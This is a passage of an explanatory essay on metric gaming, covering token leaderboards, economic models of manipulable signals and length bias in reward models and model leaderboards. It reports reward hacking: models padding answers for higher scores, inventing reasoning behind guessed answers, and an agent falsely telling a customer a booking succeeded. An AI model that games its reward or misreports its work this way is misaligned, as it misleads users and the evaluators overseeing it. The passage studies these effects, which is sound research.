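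The most prominent example was Meta, the owner of Facebook. According to the German report *Meta verzichtet auf Tokenmaxxing* (2026), the company was said to have judged its employees for almost a year mainly by how much they used AI tools, and was reportedly abandoning this approach by September. In the Quartz article *A 50-year-old economics law...*, Lopopolo (2026) refers to leaderboards at Meta that ranked staff by tokens, and lists ways to climb them. An engineer could run AI agents in circles, generate documentation that nobody would read, or ask an expensive model what to have for lunch. Lopopolo gives no figures on how common any of this was.

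However, employees had a strong incentive to waste tokens. No one reviews tokens before they are counted, so a token count lacks even the weak protection that peer review gives a count of papers. In Spence's model workers pay for their own signal, but here the employer pays, so an employee who leaves an agent running overnight loses nothing.

Counting tokens was reasonable at first, because a company that wants reluctant staff to try a new tool can use the count to see who has started and who hasn't. The count is much less useful among people who already use the tool every day, because someone who uses twice as many tokens as a colleague may be doing twice as much work or may be giving clumsy instructions.

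Managers long judged programmers by lines of code, which Bill Gates compared to measuring progress in building an aeroplane by its weight. Lopopolo cites a working paper on more than 100,000 developers in which AI coding agents increased lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%, or about seven times as much code per release. Some of the extra code may have gone into better or larger releases, and counting releases doesn't measure their quality either, but a manager who looked only at lines of code would have greatly overestimated the gain.

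The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom formally explained such effects in 1991. If a job has several parts and the employer can easily measure only some of them, rewarding those parts draws effort away from the rest. A programmer who spends an hour raising a token count has one less hour to check whether the software works. This can happen even if the employer knows that the measure is incomplete.

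### When managers forget what the measure was for

Sometimes the employer doesn't know that using more AI doesn't necessarily mean making more progress, or has stopped thinking about it. Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for managers' tendency to treat a measure of a goal as if it were the goal. Unlike gaming, surrogation doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. A manager who surrogates believes that a team that used more tokens made more progress, and so has no reason to check whether programmers are knowingly asking an AI model pointless questions to climb a ranking.

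Jongwoon Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler ran experiments on surrogation, which is treating a measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy itself. Participants acted as managers carrying out a company's strategy. Those whose pay depended on a single measure of the strategy were more likely to confuse the measure with the strategy than those whose pay depended on several. In another experiment, people who had helped to choose the strategy were less likely to confuse them.

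Lopopolo writes that surrogation tends to occur when the goal is abstract, the measure is concrete, and employees accept the measure in place of the goal, perhaps without noticing. "Becoming a company that uses AI well" is an abstract goal, and a token count is a concrete measure. Lopopolo concludes that token use at Meta stopped being a sign of AI adoption and became the objective. That fits the reports, but confirming it would require knowing what the managers believed. They may have understood that tokens were a poor measure and used them anyway, as a blunt way to change people's habits.

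The research suggests letting the people who carry out a strategy help design it, weakening the link between measures and pay, and using more than one measure. Weakening the link also helps against gaming, because padding a count then earns less. Adding measures helps only if the same trick can't raise all of them. An agent left running overnight can increase a programmer's token use, lines of code and number of code changes at once, and to a manager these would look like independent evidence that the programmer had been very productive.

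## Evaluators who know they are being gamed: models from 2016 to 2025

Many evaluators know that candidates pad their work but must still decide how much to rely on the padded feature. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this decision as a game in which the evaluator announces a rule and the candidates respond to it.

### Natural level and gaming ability

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, divide the feature that an evaluator observes into two parts:

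observed feature = natural level + m × β × gaming ability

The natural level is the level of the feature a candidate would produce if it did not affect the reward, and in this model it is also the quality the evaluator wants to know. The weight β is how much the reward rises when the feature rises by one unit. Gaming ability is how easily a given candidate can raise the feature, regardless of quality, and m is how manipulable the feature is for all candidates.

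The formula follows from a candidate's comparison of reward and effort. Adding b units of padding brings a reward of βb and takes b² / (2 × m × gaming ability) in effort, so each unit takes more effort than the last. The candidate stops when the effort of adding the next unit would equal its reward, which happens when b equals m × β × gaming ability. Doubling m halves the effort needed for any given amount of padding.

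Frankel and Kartik also interpret m as the stakes, since a candidate with more to gain will pad more. In slides on the same work, Frankel and Kartik (2020) summarize their earlier finding that higher stakes leave an observer with less information about the natural level. Campbell had made much the same claim about social indicators, but without a model.

If everyone has the same gaming ability, padding only inflates the scores, as it did when all four essay writers added 700 words. If abilities differ, padding can also change the ranking. Suppose m and β are both 1, one writer has a natural level of 7 and a gaming ability of 1, and another has a natural level of 5 and a gaming ability of 4. The evaluator sees scores of 8 and 9, ranks the weaker writer first, and can't correct the mistake without knowing how much each writer padded.

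With a lower weight, β = 0.5, both writers pad half as much, the evaluator sees 7.5 and 7, and the better writer ranks first again.

### How much information survives

To find out how much information survives in a large group, suppose that quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. The evaluator wants each candidate's reward to match their quality, and measures error as the average squared difference between the two. Giving everyone a reward equal to the average quality would produce an error of 1.

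The observed feature then has a variance of 1 + m²β², of which 1 comes from quality, so quality accounts for 1 / (1 + m²β²) of the variance. This fraction is also the best weight for predicting quality from the feature, because the regression weight is the covariance of the two, here 1, divided by the variance of the feature.

An evaluator who is unaware of gaming starts with a weight of 1. Candidates respond by padding, and the new data support a lower weight. Candidates then pad less, and the data support a somewhat higher weight. The evaluator has no reason to change the weight again once it matches the one the data support. At this fixed point, the weight β satisfies β = 1 / (1 + m²β²), or β + m²β³ = 1. It also equals the share of variation that reflects quality, so the error is 1 − β.

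| Manipulability (m) | Weight and share reflecting quality at the fixed point | Error there | Best weight to commit to | Error with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.0097 | 0.98 | 0.0096 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Frankel and Kartik give the two weights for m = 1, and the rest follow from their formulas. Making gaming ten times as hard lowers m from 10 to 1 and raises the share that reflects quality from 0.20 to 0.68. Another tenfold increase in difficulty raises that share to 0.99. Making gaming harder therefore gradually preserves more information, even if nobody stops gaming entirely.

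In Spence's model, by contrast, a uniform change in how hard it is to signal only moves the threshold, because candidates differ in one respect and whoever signals more is better. Here, a candidate with a high score may be good at the work or good at padding, and the second explanation becomes more likely when padding gets easier.

A high score is also more informative when the two abilities are positively linked. Frankel and Kartik expect this in admission tests, because family money helps with both schooling and test preparation. The link may be negative among online sellers, if those who buy fake reviews also skimp on product quality.

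An evaluator who keeps adjusting to the data won't always reach the fixed point. When m is 1, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61, and approaches 0.68. When m is 10, it falls from 1 to 0.01. Candidates then have almost no reason to pad, so the next batch of data is nearly free of padding and the evaluator raises the weight to 0.99. If the evaluator always uses only the latest batch, the weight keeps swinging between about 0.01 and 0.99. Moving only halfway towards each new estimate would bring it to 0.20. The weight also keeps swinging for any other m above 2 if the evaluator uses only the latest batch, though the swings are smaller when m is smaller.

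### Committing to a lower weight

Even at the fixed point, the evaluator can reduce error by underweighting a proxy, which means deliberately giving it less weight than its measured link with quality justifies. When m is 1, lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the error from about 0.32 to 0.29.

The error falls because the gain from less padding exceeds the loss from underweighting. With less padding, the share of variation that reflects quality rises from 0.68 to 0.74, so the smallest possible error falls from 0.32 to 0.26. Underweighting the data then adds back 0.03. Frankel and Kartik prove that underweighting always helps in their model. Near the fixed point, lowering the weight slightly does very little harm, and the resulting drop in padding more than makes up for it.

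The improvement is modest in these examples, and it requires the evaluator to keep the weight at 0.59 even after candidates have responded to it, when the data support 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would reward that batch more accurately, but the next candidates would expect the higher weight and pad accordingly.

Competition makes it harder for an evaluator to underweight a measure that can be gamed. A search engine as large as Google can decide how much website owners gain from padding their pages. A single college among hundreds has little influence on how students prepare for admission tests, so underweighting the scores makes its decisions less accurate and brings almost no benefit. Frankel and Kartik expect such colleges to end up at the fixed point, and suggest that a government rule or an agreement among the colleges could improve admissions everywhere.

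Underweighting also reduces the difference in reward between good and mediocre candidates. Someone two standard deviations above average in quality, with average gaming ability, is assessed at 1.18 above average instead of 1.36, because the evaluator is trying to discourage others from gaming.

### When a tool replaces the candidate's text

The formula assumes that gaming adds to the natural level rather than replacing it. This is reasonable when students pad their essays by hand. If two students with natural lengths of 300 and 600 words each add 300, the second student's essay is still longer.

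If both students ask a language model for a 900-word essay instead, both essays have 900 words whatever the students' natural levels, so length contains no information about either student. The evaluator can't recover that information by changing the weight on length or by learning exactly how skilled each student is at using the tool. Underweighting length can still help if it makes the reward too small to justify using the tool, but when the tool takes almost no money or effort to use, the weight has to be almost zero.

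Frankel and Kartik also analyse a related loss. If a feature has a ceiling, such as the maximum mark on a test, many candidates may reach it even if they are equally able to game it, and the evaluator can no longer tell them apart. They show in a simple model that a less sensitive rule also helps in this case.

### Raising the pass mark

Frankel and Kartik's evaluator gives rewards on a sliding scale, but many evaluators can only accept or reject. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015; conference version 2016) models this case as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". In its opening example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do better. If the school selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

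In the game, the Jury publishes a rule, and the Contestant then changes their features if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. The Jury wants to classify people by their original features. Suppose an evaluator wants candidates whose natural length, before any padding, is at least 600 words. Acceptance is worth $20 to everyone, and padding costs everyone $10 per 100 words, so nobody will add more than 200 words. The evaluator should therefore require 800. A candidate with a natural length of 610 words will spend $19 on padding to reach 800, while one at 590 would have to spend $21 and won't do it. The rule accepts the candidates the evaluator wants, although those with natural lengths below 800 have to pad.

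Hardt and colleagues extend this reasoning to many features at once. They assume that every combination of features has a price, and that moving from one combination to another costs the difference. The evaluator then loses nothing by simply accepting everyone whose combination is expensive enough. If words cost money and commas are free, for example, requiring more commas excludes nobody. When costs work this way, a computer can find a nearly optimal rule from a reasonable number of examples. For costs in general, they prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

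They also tested the approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how much spammers would lose by changing their messages. Spammers lose a lot by removing a link to malicious software, for instance, because the message no longer serves its purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the estimates were inaccurate.

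However, raising the pass mark works this well only because everyone has the same padding costs. Suppose a coached candidate pays $5 per 100 words of padding and an uncoached one pays $20. If each spends $20, the first can add 400 words and the second only 100. If the coached candidate is the weaker one and would naturally write 410 words, while the better candidate would write 690, they can reach 810 and 790. Any pass mark that admits the better candidate then also admits the weaker one.

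The higher pass mark also imposes a cost on good candidates that the evaluator's accuracy doesn't measure. In the example with equal costs, the candidate at 610 words was already good enough but had to spend $19 to pass, and an equally good candidate who refused to pad would fail. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt, 2018) calls the cost to deserving candidates the "social burden". This burden can grow as institutions protect themselves better against gaming, and the paper uses lending to argue that it is a real cost to borrowers.

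### Gaming that improves quality

In the models described so far, padding is pure waste. Other ways of raising a score can be useful, as when a student studies for a test and ends up knowing more. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, examines when an evaluator can choose a rule under which the best way to raise one's score is to do what the evaluator wants.

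Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to a student's test mark and 1 point to the homework mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark. If the two marks count equally, studying and copying both add 3 points an hour. If the test counts for more, studying is the better use of time, so the teacher can discourage copying without detecting it or making it harder.

This can fail when the student has another shortcut. If an hour of preparing to cheat in the test adds 3.5 points to the test mark, about 34 minutes of that preparation and 20 minutes of copying produce the same two marks as an hour of study, with 6 minutes to spare. No rule based on those two marks, whether a weighted sum or something more complicated, can then make studying the best option. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, in general, an evaluator can encourage an activity if and only if no mixture of other activities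 produces the same features with less effort. If any rule that rewards higher marks can encourage the activity, a simple weighted sum can too.

A teacher in that position can only make cheating slower, perhaps with an invigilator, or measure something that cheating doesn't improve. A language model that writes the homework is a faster way to copy, and it affects the teacher's choice of weights the same way any other improvement in copying does.

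Evaluators sometimes value gaming ability itself. An employer may want people who can work out what a client is looking for, and a college may want students who are good at preparing for tests. Frankel and Kartik find that their advice reverses if gaming ability matters enough. When m is 1 and the two abilities are unrelated, the evaluator should give the feature more weight than at the fixed point if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of the goal.

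### Weighting several features

Most evaluators use several features, and some are easier to game than others. Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most on the features that are easiest to manipulate. A credit score, for example, might rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much of their available credit they are using.

Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2025) develops this case, with a separate natural level and gaming ability for each feature. Ball studies an intermediary, such as a credit bureau, that combines the features into one score for somebody else to use. This can help with the problem of temptation, because a lender who sees only the score can't restore the weight of the underweighted features after borrowers have responded. It wouldn't help with a single feature, since the lender could rescale the score.

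*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), by Charles Goodhart and Christopher Hennessy, adjusts standard statistical methods to allow for manipulation. These include penalized regression, which shrinks the weights to avoid fitting noise. Frankel and Kartik point out, about an earlier draft, that most of the analysis concerns manipulation that loses no information once the evaluator has accounted for it. The analysis is therefore closer to the case in which everyone has the same gaming ability.

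Ordinary penalized regression doesn't solve the problem, because it weights features by how well they predicted quality before anybody had a reason to game them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulate a choice between a feature that predicts better and one that is harder to manipulate. As the penalty increases, LASSO, a common form of penalized regression, drops the harder-to-manipulate feature first and keeps the one that will stop working once people game it.

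They also simulate repeated retraining with three features, where half the people can manipulate their features ten times as easily as the other half. An ordinary regression has an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people respond. Retraining on the latest data reduces the error to about 1,500, but it returns to 4,200 in the next round, a swing similar to those in the one-feature model. A rule designed to account for the response has an error of 7.3 on the original data and 6.9 once people respond. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reports a similar simulation that retrained on the data from all previous rounds. The rule eventually stabilized, but it made some terrible decisions before then.

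### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested such a rule with the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi, by putting an app on the phones of 1,557 Kenyan adults. The app imitated digital lenders, which decide whom to lend to based on how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time.

In the first weeks, some participants received no incentive to change their behaviour, so the researchers could measure their natural behaviour. Others received payments for a single randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. From their responses, the researchers estimated how hard each behaviour was to change. Sending texts was the easiest to change, receiving calls was harder to change than making them, and the average length of calls was extremely hard to change. People at the 90th percentile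 of gaming ability could manipulate their behaviour twice as easily as people at the 10th.

The researchers then trained two kinds of rule to guess people's characteristics. The standard rule used LASSO, while the adjusted rule accounted for the estimated manipulation. To guess income, the standard rule added 0.625 cents for every outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for every text sent, because people with higher incomes called more and texted less. The adjusted rule reduced the weight on calls by 13% and on texts by 73%, and gave some weight to texts in the evening, which were slightly harder to manipulate.

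Finally, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they had a high income. Some learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the payments across all the characteristics the researchers used.

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
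|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The disclosed adjusted rule's error was only 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's, and 11% lower than the disclosed standard rule's. The 11% difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the adjusted rule's advantage was 5%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

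The experiment is good evidence that anticipating manipulation limits the damage, but weaker evidence that doing so produces a useful filter. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income even when nobody was manipulating it, so a rule could hardly do better than paying everyone the same amount. The experiment also ran in weekly rounds that paid a few dollars, so people had little time or reason to invent new tricks.

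Most evaluators can't run months of experiments to measure how hard each feature is to manipulate. Dropping every feature that looks easy to manipulate is simpler, but in simulations based on the Kenyan data it sometimes predicted worse, because even those features contained some information. As a cheaper alternative to experiments, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) asked 171 people, including staff and academics, to guess how Kenyans would respond to different incentives. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Even so, according to the paper's online appendix, a rule based on the guesses would achieve about four fifths of the predicted improvement for income, though none for intelligence.

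### Secret rules

The experiment also supports keeping the rule secret, because the standard rule had a smaller error when secret than the adjusted rule had when disclosed. People who knew only the goal mostly guessed wrong about how to reach it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% among people who had seen the formula.

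But the researchers never gave anyone a secret rule after showing them the disclosed version for the same characteristic. Real candidates talk to one another, and Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often work out a rule by watching whom it accepts. Björkegren and colleagues recount a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a digital lender for several months with 30 SIM cards, worked out how it approved loans, and took $30,000 in one day.

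Differences in gaming ability make scores less informative, so a rule that only some people know can be worse than a public one. Suppose that people who know the rule can raise their scores by two standard deviations of quality, and nobody else can raise theirs. If nobody knows the rule, scores reflect only quality. If everybody knows it, all scores rise by the same amount and are just as informative. If a random half know it, the boost from gaming varies as much as quality does, so only half the variation in scores reflects quality.

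The fairness objection to secrecy is that people can't correct or contest a decision if they don't know what it was based on. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Secrecy can also favour candidates who have well-informed friends or can pay a coach, because they may learn an employer's keyword list anyway.

### Random rules

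Randomness can reduce gaming without hiding anything. Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg argued in 2019 that accepting candidates partly at random can improve accuracy and reduce what people spend on manipulation. A college can only accept or reject a candidate, but randomness lets it slightly lower the candidate's chance of a place instead of rejecting them outright.

Suppose acceptance is worth $20, padding costs $6 per 100 words, and the evaluator accepts anything of at least 800 words. A candidate whose natural length is 600 words will spend $12 on padding to get in. Now suppose the chance of acceptance instead rises steadily from zero at 500 words to certainty at 1,000. Another 100 words raises the chance by 20 percentage points, which is worth $4, less than the $6 it costs, so nobody pads. But the evaluator now rejects a fifth of candidates who write 900 words and accepts a fifth of those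 who write 600.

This lottery applies underweighting to a yes-or-no decision. It deters only candidates for whom padding is expensive enough, so somebody who can pad for $3 per 100 words will still do so. Whether the lottery works better than a sharp pass mark depends on how many people can pad cheaply and how bad it is to reject a good candidate by chance.

Other kinds of randomness may achieve less than they seem to. An evaluator could announce four features and, after everyone has applied, pick one at random to judge by. A candidate who cares only about the average reward will pad each feature as much as if it were guaranteed to count for a quarter of the score, and the evaluator then learns from one feature instead of four. Björkegren and colleagues find that uncertainty about a rule reduces manipulation when people dislike risk, but in their main model, where people are indifferent to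 risk, it has no effect on average behaviour.

Randomness can also lead an evaluator to accept one candidate and reject another who is identical. In the 2020 version of their paper, Björkegren and colleagues rejected random rules because they undermine a main purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how they will be judged. This objection is strongest when the draw decides which features count. With a published lottery, a candidate with 900 words at least knows that the chance of acceptance is 80% and that another 100 words would make it certain.

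## Length bias in the scoring of language models, 2022 to 2026

A language model can end up padding its answers without anyone intending it. Developers score a model's answers and adjust the model, in many small steps, towards answers that score higher. If long answers score higher, the model's answers get longer, even if nobody involved knows that length is the reason.

### Reward models

People can't read all the answers that a model produces in training, so developers often leave the scoring to a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. To build one, they collect pairs of answers to the same question and record which answer people liked better. The reward model gives every answer a number, R, and its own training raises the number for preferred answers and lowers it for rejected ones. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts two such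 numbers into a probability:

chance that people prefer answer 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

A reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and it can come to depend on simpler proxies such as length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people had compared answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on a technical forum decided which answer was better. In RLCD, a language model had written both answers, with prompts that made one more helpful. The longer answer was preferred in only 56% of pairs in WebGPT,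 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same question, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

The reward models had learned little from most pairs and remained uncertain about them. Where they were confident, they mostly favoured the longer answer, and this caused most of their confident mistakes. A program needs knowledge to recognize a true answer, but it can pick up length from almost any text. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) count wordiness among the "survivor features" that remain after training reduces many human standards to one number.

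### Scores that rise while quality falls

Researchers need many judgements of true quality to study what happens when training optimizes heavily for a reward model's score, and collecting those judgements from people is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between the answers in 100,000 pairs. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly, or trained a language model to produce them, and scored the results with the gold model.

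The small models' scores kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one that a small model liked best, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The score peaks when d is α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the score would peak when picking from about 150 answers, and picking from 60,000 would lose about a third of the possible gain. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000.

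Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the original model worked no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed quality and error can't explain the fall in the gold score, because the gold score would then keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy score. Either the errors had a different distribution or another Goodhart mechanism caused the fall. The gold model was itself an imperfect reward model, so the experiment measured how far a proxy's scores depart from another model's scores. Human ratings might have started to fall earlier or later than the gold score did.

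### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. They sorted answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared the scores of trained and untrained models within each band. Any gain within a band had to come mostly from something other than length. They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the top score to answers of a chosen length and lower scores to shorter or longer ones. The win rates show how often each trained model's answers beat the untrained model's.

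| Preferences | Average tokens, before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The formula, which did not use the content of an answer, did about as well as the reward models. In Stack, the untrained model's answers were already near the maximum length, which may explain why length contributed less there.

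Language models imitating human judges decided the win rates, and Singhal and colleagues warned that these models might themselves favour length. But length alone did not explain the results. The longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length had apparently also made the answers more descriptive, so part of the effect attributed to length in the bands may come from useful detail.

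The researchers tried to remove the bias by discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. This worked very well on Stack, where the newly trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before any training, and beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT it left a reward model that was right 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation with length barely changed. All these experiments used small models from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

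### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Developers also use language models to compare finished models. In AlpacaEval, a popular test of this kind, the tested model responds to 805 instructions. A judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a prompt could change this percentage. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

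Their correction predicts each verdict from which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and how much longer or shorter the answer is than the baseline's. Each raises or lowers the log-odds of winning, and the effect of length levels off as the difference grows. To get the corrected score, they set the length difference to zero and leave the other two terms unchanged. Suppose a model's quality contributes −0.4 and its long answers contribute +0.6. The total of 0.2 means it wins 55% of comparisons. At equal length, the formula predicts it would win only 40%.

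The correction narrowed the range of the baseline model's scores from 22.9%–64.3% to 41.9%–51.6%. An early GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Several openly available models with long answers fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with the models' developers having exploited the bias.

The corrected ranking also agreed more closely with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on models' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though a difference of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

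The correction assumes that length itself adds nothing to quality. If a model's answers are longer because they contain more useful information, the formula will count some of their real quality as a length effect. The correction also created a new weakness. Deliberately manipulated answers won 3.7% of comparisons under the original rule, but scored 25.9% under the first version of the new one and 12.2% after the researchers adjusted it.

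### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It ranks the models by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to these human votes rather than to a program's predictions. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added four features to the formula: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Each model's strength is then an estimate of how it would do against an opponent with the same style.

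LMSYS divided each difference between two answers by their combined total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a small one. The coefficient was 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text, so a length advantage of one standard deviation raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 56%.

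| Model | Rank without correction | Length corrected | Formatting corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Formatting affected some models' ranks more than its small coefficients suggest, because a model's rank depends on how unusual its style is as well as how much voters care about it. Claude 3 Opus gained two places when LMSYS corrected for length alone and eight when it corrected for formatting alone.

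These results complicate the case for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues had measured it against the uncorrected Arena ranking, but the Arena's voters also liked long answers. Correcting the automatic judge's verdicts for length still brought them closer to the voters', presumably because the judge's bias was much stronger than theirs.

LMSYS cautioned that its analysis was observational. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the correction can't separate the effect of the added length from the effect of the explanation. Measuring the effect of length alone would require varying it while keeping the content the same, and LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials.

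### New features to correct for

In April 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, added tone and emoji to the correction. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Emoji made almost no difference. Length remained by far the strongest feature, with a coefficient of 0.238, so voters still favored longer answers after eight months of published corrections. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the corrected ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

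Meta had entered a different version of Maverick from the one it released. In a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its policies. This is good evidence that Meta tuned a model to please voters. It doesn't show that the earlier correction for length made developers turn to tone, since cheerful answers would have appealed to voters anyway.

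Other rankings adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) found that users strongly preferred longer, formatted answers, and its ranking adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. But a correction that suits one kind of question may not suit another. In August 2025 LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that style had different effects on answers to web searches, and the site went back to the uncorrected formula for ranking those answers.

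Changing how people vote can also introduce new biases. The site, now called Arena, began turning some ordinary chats into contests between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. In May 2026 Arena added terms for both biases to its formula.

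Two of Arena's newer scores for agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools, rewarded only recovery from errors, so a model that made no errors got no credit. One measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, which gave a model that made more mistakes more chances to earn credit. The other measured how quickly a model recovered from failed computer commands. Arena redefined both scores in the autumn of 2026, a few months after the agent ranking began.

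Automatic scoring has returned to the public rankings. Arena launched its AutoEval scores, which come from reward models trained on millions of votes, in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. Arena reports that its reward model for text predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose models such as GPT-5. But voters like long, cheerful answers, and a model that predicts their votes well will have learned this preference unless someone removes it. Predicting preferences may also be the wrong aim. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that the preferences of model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model had been trained to behave.

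### Grading against checked outcomes

Developers can avoid some of this by using a program to compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or to run tests on code. Extra words alone then don't increase the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that such checks are narrow. A model that guesses the right answer and invents the reasoning gets the same reward as one that works it out.

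For many tasks, checking the result is also too slow or risky. Testers don't want to issue a real refund just to find out whether an agent handled the request properly, so a judge has to read a record of what the agent did. A careless judge will pass an agent that failed if its closing message sounds confident.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to prevent this by using checked outcomes to write the judge's instructions. They began with a general rubric, or list of criteria, and had a small language model grade 85 customer-service attempts whose true results they knew. A program then gave the model its mistakes and the correct verdicts, and prompted it to write a better rubric. After several rounds, they kept the version that did best on 26 other attempts. It listed evidence for the judge to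 look for, such as failed log-ins, "order not found" messages and confirmation that the request had gone through.

They tested it on 62 new attempts, of which 52 had failed. The general rubric passed nine of the failures and the new one passed six. The paper describes this as about half as many, but six is a third fewer than nine. The two judges disagreed on only three attempts, and the new rubric was right each time. In one, the booking system had reported that the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded.

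Three cases are very little evidence, because if the rubrics were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same one a quarter of the time. With either rubric, the judge recognized only two of the ten successes, and a judge that marked every attempt a failure would have been right more often overall. In a second test, on online shopping, the judge passed 22 of 47 failures with the new rubric and 23 with the old one. With the new rubric, it ranked the purchases somewhat better, but its scores were further from the true ones.

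Showing a judge known outcomes doesn't always help. Given the general rubric and four examples with their true results, the judge wrongly passed 17 of the 52 failures, nearly twice as many as with no examples.

Length did not mislead the judge in this study. With either rubric, it passed none of the 17 failures with the longest records and made its mistakes on shorter ones. Language models that graded school essays likewise gave long essays less credit than teachers did. Bias toward length therefore seems to depend on the judge, its instructions and the material, and a correction developed for one judge may be wrong for another.

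A learned rubric is still a list of proxies. Quinn and colleagues applied theirs to agents that had not been trained to satisfy it. An agent trained against the rubric could learn to produce the confirmations it rewards without doing the work, and the rubric would then have to be relearned from new outcomes.

### The equilibrium argument

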